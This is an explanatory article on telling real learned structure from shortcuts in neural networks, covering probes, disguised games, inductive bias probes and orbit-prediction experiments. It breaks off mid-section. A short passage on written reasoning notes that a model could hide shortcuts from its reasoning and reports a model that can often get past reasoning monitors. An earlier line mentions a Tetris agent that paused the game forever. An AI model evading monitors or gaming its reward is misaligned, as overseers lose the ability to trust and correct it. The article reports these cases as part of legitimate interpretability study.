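# Testing from the inside whether a trained agent learned general structure or a shortcut

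## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internal workings of trained neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines it as work on the mechanisms behind generalisation, which is a network's ability to give right answers on inputs that were not in its training data. Researchers often look inside a network to find out whether it scores well because it has learned the general structure of the task or because it exploits a cue that happens to work on the data at hand. Two networks can give the same answers to every test question and still compute them in very different ways, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, so a test score often cannot distinguish these two explanations.

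The problem is easiest to study where the structure is mathematical. Nobody can state exactly what makes something a picture of a cow, but the rule for adding two numbers fits on one line. When researchers can state the rule, they know which quantity a network should compute if it has learned the general structure, and they can look for that quantity inside the network.

### Networks, activations and the residual stream

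A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a list of numbers as input and passes it through a series of steps called layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by some of the parameters, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to each total, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The list of numbers a layer computes for a given input is its activation. Parameters stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the input. The last layer usually gives each possible answer a score, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

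Training sets the parameters. In the most familiar kind, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples with known answers, measures how far off the outputs are, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers choose the examples and the measure of error, but they do not choose how the network arrives at its answers, and as Sharkey and colleagues note, they almost never know how it does so.

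Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers) and keeps a separate list of numbers for each. One kind of layer, attention, copies information from one token's list to another's. The other main kind, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's list by itself. Neither kind replaces the list. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. For one token, after two rounds of attention and MLP, it is

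x₂ = x₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂

where x₀ is the list that stands for the token at the start, and each A and M is what an attention layer or an MLP added.

Whatever an early layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it, so information can be there even if nothing later depends on it. The individual numbers in the list also need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space of activations, along with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. A quantity such as a sum may therefore be spread across hundreds of numbers, and a researcher who inspects them one at a time will miss it.

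In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent observes the state of an environment, such as the screen of a game, and chooses an action. It sometimes receives a number, the reward, and training makes the choices that led to more reward more likely. The designers supply the reward but not the right actions, so an agent can collect reward in ways they did not foresee. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris and instead learned to pause the game so that it never lost.

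### Shortcuts and structural variables

The modern use of the word "shortcut" comes from a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues. It grouped several older ideas under that name, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The paper defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. It sorts rules by how widely they work. Of all possible rules, some fit the training examples. Some of those also work in distribution, meaning on new examples drawn in the same way as the training data. Fewer still also work out of distribution, meaning on examples drawn in a way the training data did not cover. Shortcuts are rules that work in distribution but not out of distribution.

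One demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small three-layer network easily sorted new pictures of the same kind. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other places, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location, not shape. Shape was the intended rule, but location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) fitted the training pictures equally well.

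Networks have improved greatly since then, but they still use shortcuts. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a puzzle in which OpenAI's model o3, since superseded, had to infer a rule from a few demonstrations. The intended rule depended on a grey template. The model's rule was to delete the most frequent colour, which happened to be grey in every demonstration.

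Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended rule is subjective, and that people mostly cannot formalise it for complex problems. In mathematical tasks and board games, however, the rules determine which quantities are relevant for every input, such as the remainder of a sum or the arrangement of pieces on the board. Such a quantity is a structural variable. A network that computes it and answers from it will be right wherever the rules hold, whereas a network that relies on a shortcut cue will be right only where the cue agrees with the rules. If a test contains only inputs where they agree, both networks will get the same score.

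### Adding modulo 5

Suppose a network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 4, and must output (a+b) mod 5, the remainder after dividing the sum by 5. This works like a clock with five hours, so 3 + 4 wraps around to 2. There are 25 possible questions, and the table shows in bold the ten whose sum reaches 5 and wraps around.

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
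| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | **0** |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | **0** | **1** |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | **0** | **1** | **2** |
| 4 | 4 | **0** | **1** | **2** | **3** |

A shortcut that adds the two numbers and never wraps around is right on the 15 plain pairs and wrong on the ten bold ones, where it gives 5, 6, 7 or 8. A network that can only output 0 to 4 might answer 4 whenever the sum is too big, which is also wrong on all ten. If the test draws every pair equally often, the shortcut scores 60%, which is clearly a failure. It scores 95% if only 5% of the test questions wrap, and 100% if none do. At 95%, it makes fifty errors on a thousand questions, and these look like ordinary noise until someone sorts them and sees that they are all on wrapping pairs.

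The shortcut is plausible. Networks are well known to learn ordinary addition easily and modular addition with difficulty, and *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) attributes the difficulty to wrapping. It proposes labeling some training examples with the remainder for a larger modulus, a multiple of the original, so that fewer sums wrap. A network trained on few wrapping sums can fit nearly all its data with ordinary addition.

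Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply a philosophical puzzle from Saul Kripke to the testing of AI. Kripke imagined a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 and is now asked for 68 + 57. The person's past sums fit addition, which gives 125, but they fit equally well with "quus", an invented operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. No finite list of past sums rules out every operation of this kind. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite set of examples, even examples from outside the training distribution, does not by itself establish that a model has acquired the rule. The models they tested on addition were nearly perfect at the number lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers.

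Modulo 5 mostly avoids this problem because a tester can ask all 25 questions. The tester then knows whether the network is right on every question, but not how it reaches its answers.

### Solving, containing and using

Three questions need separate answers: whether the network solves the task, whether the structural variable is decodable from its activations, and whether the network uses that variable to produce its answer. A variable is decodable if a probe, a small model trained afterwards on the frozen activations, can predict it.

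Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define the distinction mathematically. They split the network at some layer. The first part, f₁, turns the input into an activation z, and the rest, f₂, turns z into the output. The layer contains a variable m if some simple function g recovers it, so that g(z) = m. The function must be simple because a complicated one could compute m itself. A layer can contain m even if f₂ doesn't use it. For the network to use m in the fullest sense, the output must depend on z only through m, so that f₂(z) = φ(g(z)) for some function φ. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find such a complete account of a system like ChatGPT, but think it possible for a network trained on modular addition. They also define a weaker condition, in which the variable determines only one aspect of the output. A variable that describes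 the hidden state of an environment, and that the network uses to choose its outputs, is usually called a world model.

The three questions can have different answers. A lookup table with 25 entries solves addition modulo 5 perfectly without adding anything. Li and colleagues similarly describe a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards from a stored list of move sequences. It is always right, but they say it would be unhelpful to call it a model of the game. Withholding some pairs from training helps to expose a lookup table. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) considers addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 pairs, and notes that a memorised solution has no particular reason to succeed on pairs left out of training.

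The network that never wraps holds the plain sum in its activations, and a probe flexible enough to turn 7 into 2 can recover the correct remainder from them. So a probe can decode the structural variable from a network that gets the answer wrong.

A network may also contain a variable and answer correctly without using it. Suppose the structural variable is decodable from one half of an activation, while all the later layers use only the other half. A probe would find the variable without showing how the network reaches its answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the distinction between represented and used information one of their principles for the field. The concern is practical, since *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) found that some of the intermediate quantities in a formula were substantially decodable from a transformer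 before it had any training. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to generalise over a wide enough range of tasks must have a model of its environment encoded in its behaviour, but adds that the theorem does not show that the agent uses that model, for example to plan.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, points out that people use the word "represents" for anything from a correlated signal that a probe can extract to a signal that changes the network's behavior when someone edits that signal.

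In modular addition, the structural variable is also the answer. The last layer of any network that answers correctly must contain it, so finding it there is not evidence that the network learned general structure. Li and colleagues exclude such cases, along with those in which the same simple function could have recovered the variable from the raw input. Better evidence comes from layers before the answer appears, or from tasks where the variable and the answer differ, such as predicting moves in a board game, where the network never has to output the board.

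The line between structure and shortcut is sometimes blurred. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four language models, including Meta's Llama 3, and located the parts that do arithmetic. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (a neuron is a single number in an MLP's activation) were enough to produce correct answers. Most of them responded to some simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron raised the scores of all answers between 150 and 180, others favoured other groups of numbers, and 158 got the highest total. The paper found neither a general algorithm nor a memorised list, and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Those models are several generations old, so the result doesn't show how current ones add, but a model could still work in a way that is neither.

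One can build a bag of the same kind for addition modulo 5. Adding 0 leaves the other number unchanged. Adding 4 lowers the other number by one, unless it is 0. Two numbers that sum to 5 give 0. These rules cover 18 of the 25 pairs, and a few more would cover the rest. The result would be right on every input, so it would not be a shortcut, although no part of it computes a remainder in general. Li and colleagues suspect that many real networks mix a world model with assorted heuristics. For those networks, the useful question is how much of the behaviour the structural variable explains.

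Researchers have several kinds of evidence. The easiest to collect is behaviour, the outputs a network gives to well-chosen inputs. Probes test whether a variable can be decoded from the network's activations. Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between activations for different inputs with the distances that the task's structure predicts. Interventions remove part of a network, or overwrite its activations with those from another input, to see whether the answer changes as it should if the network uses the variable. Full reverse engineering reconstructs the whole computation step by step, which takes so much work that researchers have mostly done it for small networks on exact tasks. All of these methods depend on the inputs the researcher picks, because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses, a mechanistic explanation always concerns a particular behaviour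 on a particular set of examples. Someone who studied the never-wrapping network only on the 15 plain pairs could examine its internals and still wrongly conclude that it had learned the rule.

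## What behaviour alone can and cannot show

Behavioural tests need only a network's answers, so anyone who can run the network can carry them out. A network that learned a shortcut can pass some of these tests much more easily than others. The most common test, accuracy on held-out data, is also the weakest. Developers collect this data with the training data but do not train on it.

### Held-out questions and held-out families

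A held-out set has the same imbalances as the data it came from. If few training sums wrap, few held-out sums do, and the network that never wraps still scores well. Held-out accuracy is better at catching a lookup table, but this depends on the split. Since a + b = b + a, a table that ignores the order of the numbers can answer 3 + 1 from its entry for 1 + 3. A random split of the 25 pairs will usually leave the reverse of a held-out pair in the training data.

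A stronger design holds out a whole family of inputs. Barman and colleagues did this by testing addition on numbers longer than those in training. For addition modulo 5, suppose the developers hold out the three pairs whose plain sum is 6 (2 + 4, 3 + 3 and 4 + 2). The network that never wraps gets all three wrong. So does a network that adds normally and has memorised the other seven wrapping pairs as exceptions, although it makes no errors in training. A network that has learned to subtract 5 gets them right. If the developers had held out the four pairs that sum to 3, all three networks would have passed, so the test works only if the suspected shortcut and the general rule give different answers on the held-out family.

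Holding out all ten wrapping pairs isn't a fair test, because a network that has never seen a sum wrap cannot learn that sums do. Plain addition fits all its training data, so the network's failure would reflect a gap in the training set. When only the sums of 6 are missing, the network can still learn wrapping from the pairs that sum to 5, 7 and 8.

### Disguised versions of a task

A disguise keeps the structure of a task and changes its surface. One could replace the digits with the letters A to E, or ask which day of a five-day week comes four days after day 3. This suits language models, which can read a new set of rules, but not a small network trained only on digits. A model that has memorised answers in the familiar notation should do worse in the new one. But a model that adds without wrapping makes the same mistakes in letters as in digits, so rewording won't reveal the shortcut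 if the tester asks only about pairs whose sum doesn't wrap.

A cleverer relabeling will expose the never-wrapping network. It doubles every number and takes the remainder after dividing by 5, so that 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 become 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. Every true sum stays true, but some sums that didn't wrap now do. For example, 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 + 4 = 1. Three of the fifteen plain pairs become wrapping pairs, and the network's answers to those three don't match its original answers. The tester can find the mismatch without knowing any right answers, by checking whether the answer to the doubled question is the original answer doubled in the same way.

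Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised the game of Nim, which has an exact solution. Players take turns removing stones from one of several piles, and in this version whoever takes the last stone loses. The structural variable is the Nim-sum, which is zero when the pile sizes, written in binary, have an even number of ones in every column. A player who has to move when the Nim-sum is zero will lose against perfect play, though a separate rule applies once no pile has more than one stone. The games started from piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 (001, 011, 101 and 111 in binary). The last column has four ones and the other two have two each, so the second player can always win.

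In one disguise, the piles became light bulbs and players dimmed them. In another, which the study calls Inverse Nim, players added stones until the piles reached fixed target sizes, and whoever completed the targets lost. Every disguise allowed the same sequences of moves as the original game. Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent, and Rada and Lisý counted how often it chose an optimal move, leaving out positions where no move could be a mistake.

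On Inverse Nim, a disguised version of Nim, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose an optimal move every time, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did so 99.2% of the time. Yet only 75.7% of GPT-5.4's reasoning summaries and 71.3% of GLM-5.2's mentioned Nim by name. The disguise lowered some smaller models' scores more. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, chose an optimal move 98.0% of the time on ordinary Nim and 91.7% of the time on Inverse Nim.

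Rada and Lisý take this as a sign that the models reason about the position and do not just recall a strategy. The result does rule out recall that depends on familiar wording. But a model may recognise Nim without writing the name, so, as they note, the naming rates are lower bounds on recognition. It could then apply the Nim-sum rule from memory. It could also do without the rule, because piles of at most 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones allow only 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 384 positions, few enough to search. Both methods lead to the same moves. The length of the reasoning gives a slight hint about which one a model used. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both played ordinary Nim perfectly, but Gemini wrote about 700 tokens per move and GPT-5.4 about 2,000. Rada and Lisý suggest that Gemini computed the Nim-sum more directly.

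The same study disguised tic-tac-toe as a contest to collect three numbers that add up to 15, which is the same game because the numbers 1 to 9 fit into a square whose rows, columns and diagonals all have that sum. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose optimal moves 95.6% of the time on the ordinary game and 99.1% when every number was raised by 5, making the winning total 30, though only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries for that version named tic-tac-toe. On a version told as a story about jumping across a river, Flash Lite fell to 70.3%, and Qwen 3.5 fell to 72.1% from 94.9% on the ordinary game. The study's abstract describes performance as largely unchanged by the disguises, which is fair for the strongest models but hard to reconcile with drops of more than twenty points.

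### Written reasoning is also behaviour

Counting how often a model names Nim means reading its written reasoning, the text that many current models produce before they answer. This text is another output, not a view of the model's internals, and training could change it without changing what the model does. If developers penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a shortcut, the model could stop mentioning shortcuts but still take them.

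Thezvi's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's safety report for the model, according to which the company avoids training directly against the monitors that read a model's reasoning, so that the monitoring stays useful. The post also reports that Argon can often get past such monitors when it has a reason to, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. Written reasoning is therefore probably better evidence on problems that a model can't solve without writing out the steps than on problems like addition modulo 5, which it can.

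### Adapting to a new task

A tester can train the network on something new instead of changing the questions, then look at how it generalises. The usual way is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a network from its existing parameters on a small new dataset.

For addition modulo 5, the tester could invent a label that depends only on the remainder: "yes" for 0, 1 and 3, "no" for 2 and 4. The fine-tuning data include 1 + 1 but leave out 3 + 4, which has the same remainder, 2. A network that already computes remainders should give both pairs the same label, whereas one that holds the plain sum has 2 for the first pair and 7 for the second, and nothing in its earlier training links them.

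Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found*, turned this idea into a general procedure. They call it an inductive bias probe, inductive bias being a learner's tendency to settle on some functions and not others when the data allow several. Despite the name, it reads a network's behaviour and never looks at its activations. It works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate world model, in the form of a function φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. For modulo 5, φ(a, b) would be the remainder.
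2. Make 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The labels are arbitrary, but within a dataset they depend only on the state. If there are finitely many states, a coin flip can decide whether a state gets 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Ask all 100 copies about the same held-out inputs, and compare the answers for pairs of inputs.

Write m(x) for the answer that a copy gives to input x. The probe then computes two scores, averaged over the copies:

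- respecting state = the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′)
- distinguishing state = 1 − the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

Both scores are necessary because a network that gives every input the same answer respects state perfectly but distinguishes nothing. For the published figures, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The probe doesn't measure accuracy, because a small dataset leaves some states unlabelled and there is no single right way to label them. An advantage over reading activations is that the probe doesn't depend on how the network encodes the state, only on whether it treats equal states alike.

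In one of their tests, which was nearly as simple as modular addition, a walker moves left or right along a line of five positions, and the network predicts each move from the earlier ones. Every type of network they trained always gave a legal move as its top prediction. But a transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, while an LSTM, an older design that processes its input one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The networks tended to group together positions that allow the same next moves, such as the three in the middle of the line. Networks trained on the board game Othello grouped boards in much the same way.

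### Orbits without Newton

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to predict the positions of planets would learn anything like Newton's law of gravitation. Kepler's finding that planets move in ellipses is enough to predict those positions. Newton's law explains the ellipses and also applies to problems that have nothing to do with them.

The training data were 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets, totalling 20 billion tokens. The simulation divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so a position became a pair of tokens. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next token. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values (R² > 0.9999). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than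 that of a baseline that assumes the planet doesn't move.

The inductive bias probe gave a very different result. In Newton's theory, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the made-up labels were simple functions of that state. After fine-tuning on these labels, the network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

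Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force. Its predictions for our solar system were poor with 1% of the true forces as training data. They repeated the exercise on about 10,000 solar systems, predicting only the strength of the force. They ran symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of the predictions. The correct formula is m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

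| Sample | Formula that fitted the network's forces | Quantities in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | r, m₂ |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | m₁ |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | m₁ |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | r, m₁ |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | m₂ |

No two formulas agree, and three don't contain the distance. As a control, the experimenters gave the true state to a simple model that predicts from the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered the right law in all five samples, so the force data and the search did not cause the failure.

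It matters that the control received the masses while the transformer had to infer them, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun and so can't be inferred from the positions. Two steps reduce this problem. The fine-tuning data included two true force values from every test system, and only the distance varies within a system. The team also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. Its forces fitted m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

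In a smaller test, the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, received 450 positions of a planet with ten force values. The prompt did not say that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor. Their training text had certainly included Newton's law, so a model can learn a law and still fail to apply it unprompted.

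### A network that does encode the force

The orbit result shows that a model can predict orbits almost perfectly without learning the underlying law. It doesn't show that transformers can't learn the law, and Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the training setup caused the failure.

Liu and colleagues first object that each of the 7,000 bins starts out as a random list of numbers, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions have no more in common than two distant ones. In the original network, they could recover the coordinates from these lists only with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly compute distances, let alone a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues therefore used plain coordinates, and added noise to the past positions during training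 so that small errors would not build up.

These changes alone did not produce a Newtonian network. The decisive one was to shorten the context, the number of past positions that the network can use, from 100 to 2. Newton's law determines a planet's next position from the last two. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² · a(t)

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun and a is its acceleration, which points at the sun and shrinks with the square of the distance. The first two terms just continue the motion in a straight line. To do better, the network has to supply the third, and that is the gravitational force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions it has another option, which is to work out the ellipse and follow it.

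The activations fit this account. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, recovered the force better with a context of 2 (R² of about 0.999) than with a context of 100 (about 0.9). It recovered the quantities that define the ellipse better with the longer context (about 0.998) than with the shorter one (about 0.9).

Choosing by prediction error would have favoured the long-context networks, which predicted orbits better because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. It also isn't obvious that fitting ellipses is a shortcut. In both sets of simulations the planets don't pull on one another, so every orbit is an ellipse and the rule never fails. It would become a shortcut in a system where a third body bends the orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian network would cope with situations far outside its training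 data.

Their experiment also differed from the earlier one. They fixed the strength of the sun's gravity, which varied from system to system in the original data, and used one time interval between observations where the original had two. They looked for the force in the activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues asked the network to predict it, and a network could have the force in its activations but fail to predict it when asked. With the sun's gravity fixed, a planet's acceleration depends only on its current position, which the network receives as input, so some of that R² of 0.999 may reflect the input rather than anything the network learned.

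## How probes work and what keeps their scores honest

Liu and colleagues used a probe to get their R² of 0.999 for gravitational force. Probes are popular because they take little compute and work on any network whose activations a researcher can record. But a high score may not reflect what the network learned in training. The probe may have learned the task itself, a probe on an untrained network may score almost as well, or the answer may be easy to read from the input, as it may have been for the planets.

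### Fitting a probe

1. Freeze the network, so that nothing the researcher does afterwards changes it.
2. Run it on many inputs and save the activation h at one layer for each input.
3. Label each input with the value y of the variable in question. For the sum 3 + 4 modulo 5, the label is 2.
4. Set some inputs aside, and fit a small model on the rest that predicts y from h.
5. Score the small model on the inputs set aside.
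6. Repeat at every layer, to see where the variable becomes decodable.

The simplest choice in step 4 is a linear probe. For each possible value k it computes a score, w_k·h + b_k, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation plus a constant. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k | h) = exp(w_k·h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j)

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights and constants that minimise the cross-entropy loss over the n training inputs,

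L = −(1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i | h_i)

An input adds nothing to the loss if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 1, and adds more as that probability falls towards 0. For a continuous variable, such as a force, the probe outputs a single weighted sum and is trained to minimise the squared error, and its score is R².

A linear probe can be fully accurate only if a flat boundary can separate any two values of the variable. A layer can contain the variable without meeting this condition. Suppose a layer holds only the plain sum a + b, as one number. Sums of 0 and 5 both have remainder 0, but the sums between them have other remainders, so no linear probe can get all of them right. A nonlinear probe can, and the usual choice is a small MLP, which computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)). Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, g replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax is the conversion to probabilities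 shown above. The outputs of g are the probe's hidden units. With enough of them, the probe can fit almost any pattern, including patterns that the network never computed.

### When the probe learns the task

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn unaided by giving it a second task with made-up labels. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word in a sentence as one of 45 types, such as singular noun or adjective. The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo could encode these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on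 the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but it predicted random tags nearly as well, so its score is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. Reducing it to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, was the usual way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not help.

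Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe was using the words' identities to predict their tags.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea of holding probes back. They define probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much the activation R reduces uncertainty about the property T:

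I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the average number of bits needed to state T, and H(T | R) is the average number still needed once R is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss can never be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives an estimate that is at or below the true information R carries about T. A more accurate probe gives a closer estimate. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex.

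They also object to the control task itself. It gives every word a single tag, while a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, even though knowing a language requires memorising a great deal.

They accept an awkward consequence of their argument, which is that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but not about the network. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about anything else. A network computes its activations from its input, so they cannot hold more information about a property than the input does. If different sentences always produce different activations, which is almost certain, the activations hold exactly as much. A perfect probe would therefore get the same result from any network as from the raw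 text.

In modular addition, for example, any layer from which a and b can still be recovered holds complete information about the remainder, even in an untrained network. The amount of information therefore can't distinguish general structure from a shortcut. The test is instead how easily a simple probe can extract that information. Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous measure of ease of extraction but did not propose one.

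Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, did. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both use the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. The cost has to cover the probe as well, because the receiver doesn't start with a fitted one. In their online code, the sender transmits the first small block of labels with no model, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then fit the same probe to that block, use it to compress the next block, refit it to everything sent so far, and continue:

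total length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe fitted to all earlier blocks)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block. A probe that needs many examples to learn the pattern uses more bits early on, so a short code means the pattern is easy to find. A second version directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large MLP probe. On ELMo's first layer, its accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, a seemingly small difference, but the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. Without a model, the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits. On the word vectors that feed ELMo's first layer, accuracy was lower on the real tags (93.7%) than on the random ones (96.3%), but the real tags still had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits against 302. Voita and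 Titov describe the codes for random tags as at least twice as long, which is true of ELMo's two main layers but not quite of the word vectors. Across ten probes of different sizes and shapes, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags eight times, but the random tags never had the shorter code.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Besides using a control task, which changes the labels, one can keep the original labels and run the probe on an untrained copy of the network, with its random starting parameters. Probes do surprisingly well on untrained copies. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged words with 96.3% accuracy from a layer with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors, compared with 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. Random layers scramble their input but preserve most of the information in it, so a probe can still identify the word and learn its usual tag.

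*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods produce false findings like those in a 2009 brain-scanning study. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance. The paper argues that researchers should run the same analysis on randomised networks before they believe a result.

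The proposed test works like this. Compute the score T_obs on the trained network. Draw new random parameters B times, run the whole procedure on each random network, and record each score T_b. Then

p = (1 + number of random networks with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

The paper applied the test to BERT, an early transformer from Google, using a linear probe to predict whether film reviews were positive. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. In part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers may still contain information about grammar, because much of the score was available from the words before any trained layer processed them.

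A third experiment kept the trained word vectors of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and randomised only the layers above them. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through the random layers lowered it to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last few layers the difference between the two was highly significant. So training the layers added something, but most of the score came from the word vectors.

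What the test can detect depends on which parameters are randomised. Randomising every parameter tests whether training mattered at all. Randomising everything except the trained word vectors tests whether the layers above them add anything. Randomising a single block tests whether the finding depends on that block. Code length is a more sensitive measure than accuracy here too. In another tagging experiment with ELMo, Voita and Titov got 97.8% accuracy from a trained layer and 95.7% from a random one, but the code lengths were 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the random one.

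### When the input gives the answer away

Even a large gain over an untrained network doesn't show that the network inferred anything difficult, because training may only have made an obvious cue easier to read. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) therefore compares each probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best possible score from a set of simple inputs that the researcher chooses before seeing the probe's results. The ceiling is the best possible score from the network's full input.

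Both follow from a fact about prediction. Let T be the variable, O the simple inputs and I the full input. The prediction from O with the smallest squared error is the average value of T among all cases that share the same O, and the error that remains is the variance of T within those cases. R² is 1 minus the error divided by the total variance, so

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

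where E averages over all cases. The ceiling can't be below the floor, because I includes O. No probe can beat the ceiling except by luck on a finite sample, because the network computes its activations from I. The gap between the two is the headroom, and the useful number is the share of it that the probe recovers:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tried this on scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. The variable was how precisely a gene's average activity can be estimated from a set of cells. That precision depends on how thoroughly the machine sequenced each cell, which the model can mostly read from its input, and on how much the gene's activity really varies from cell to cell, which the model has to infer. Garg used sequencing depth alone for the floor. The published shares imply ceilings of about 0.97 in both datasets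 below.

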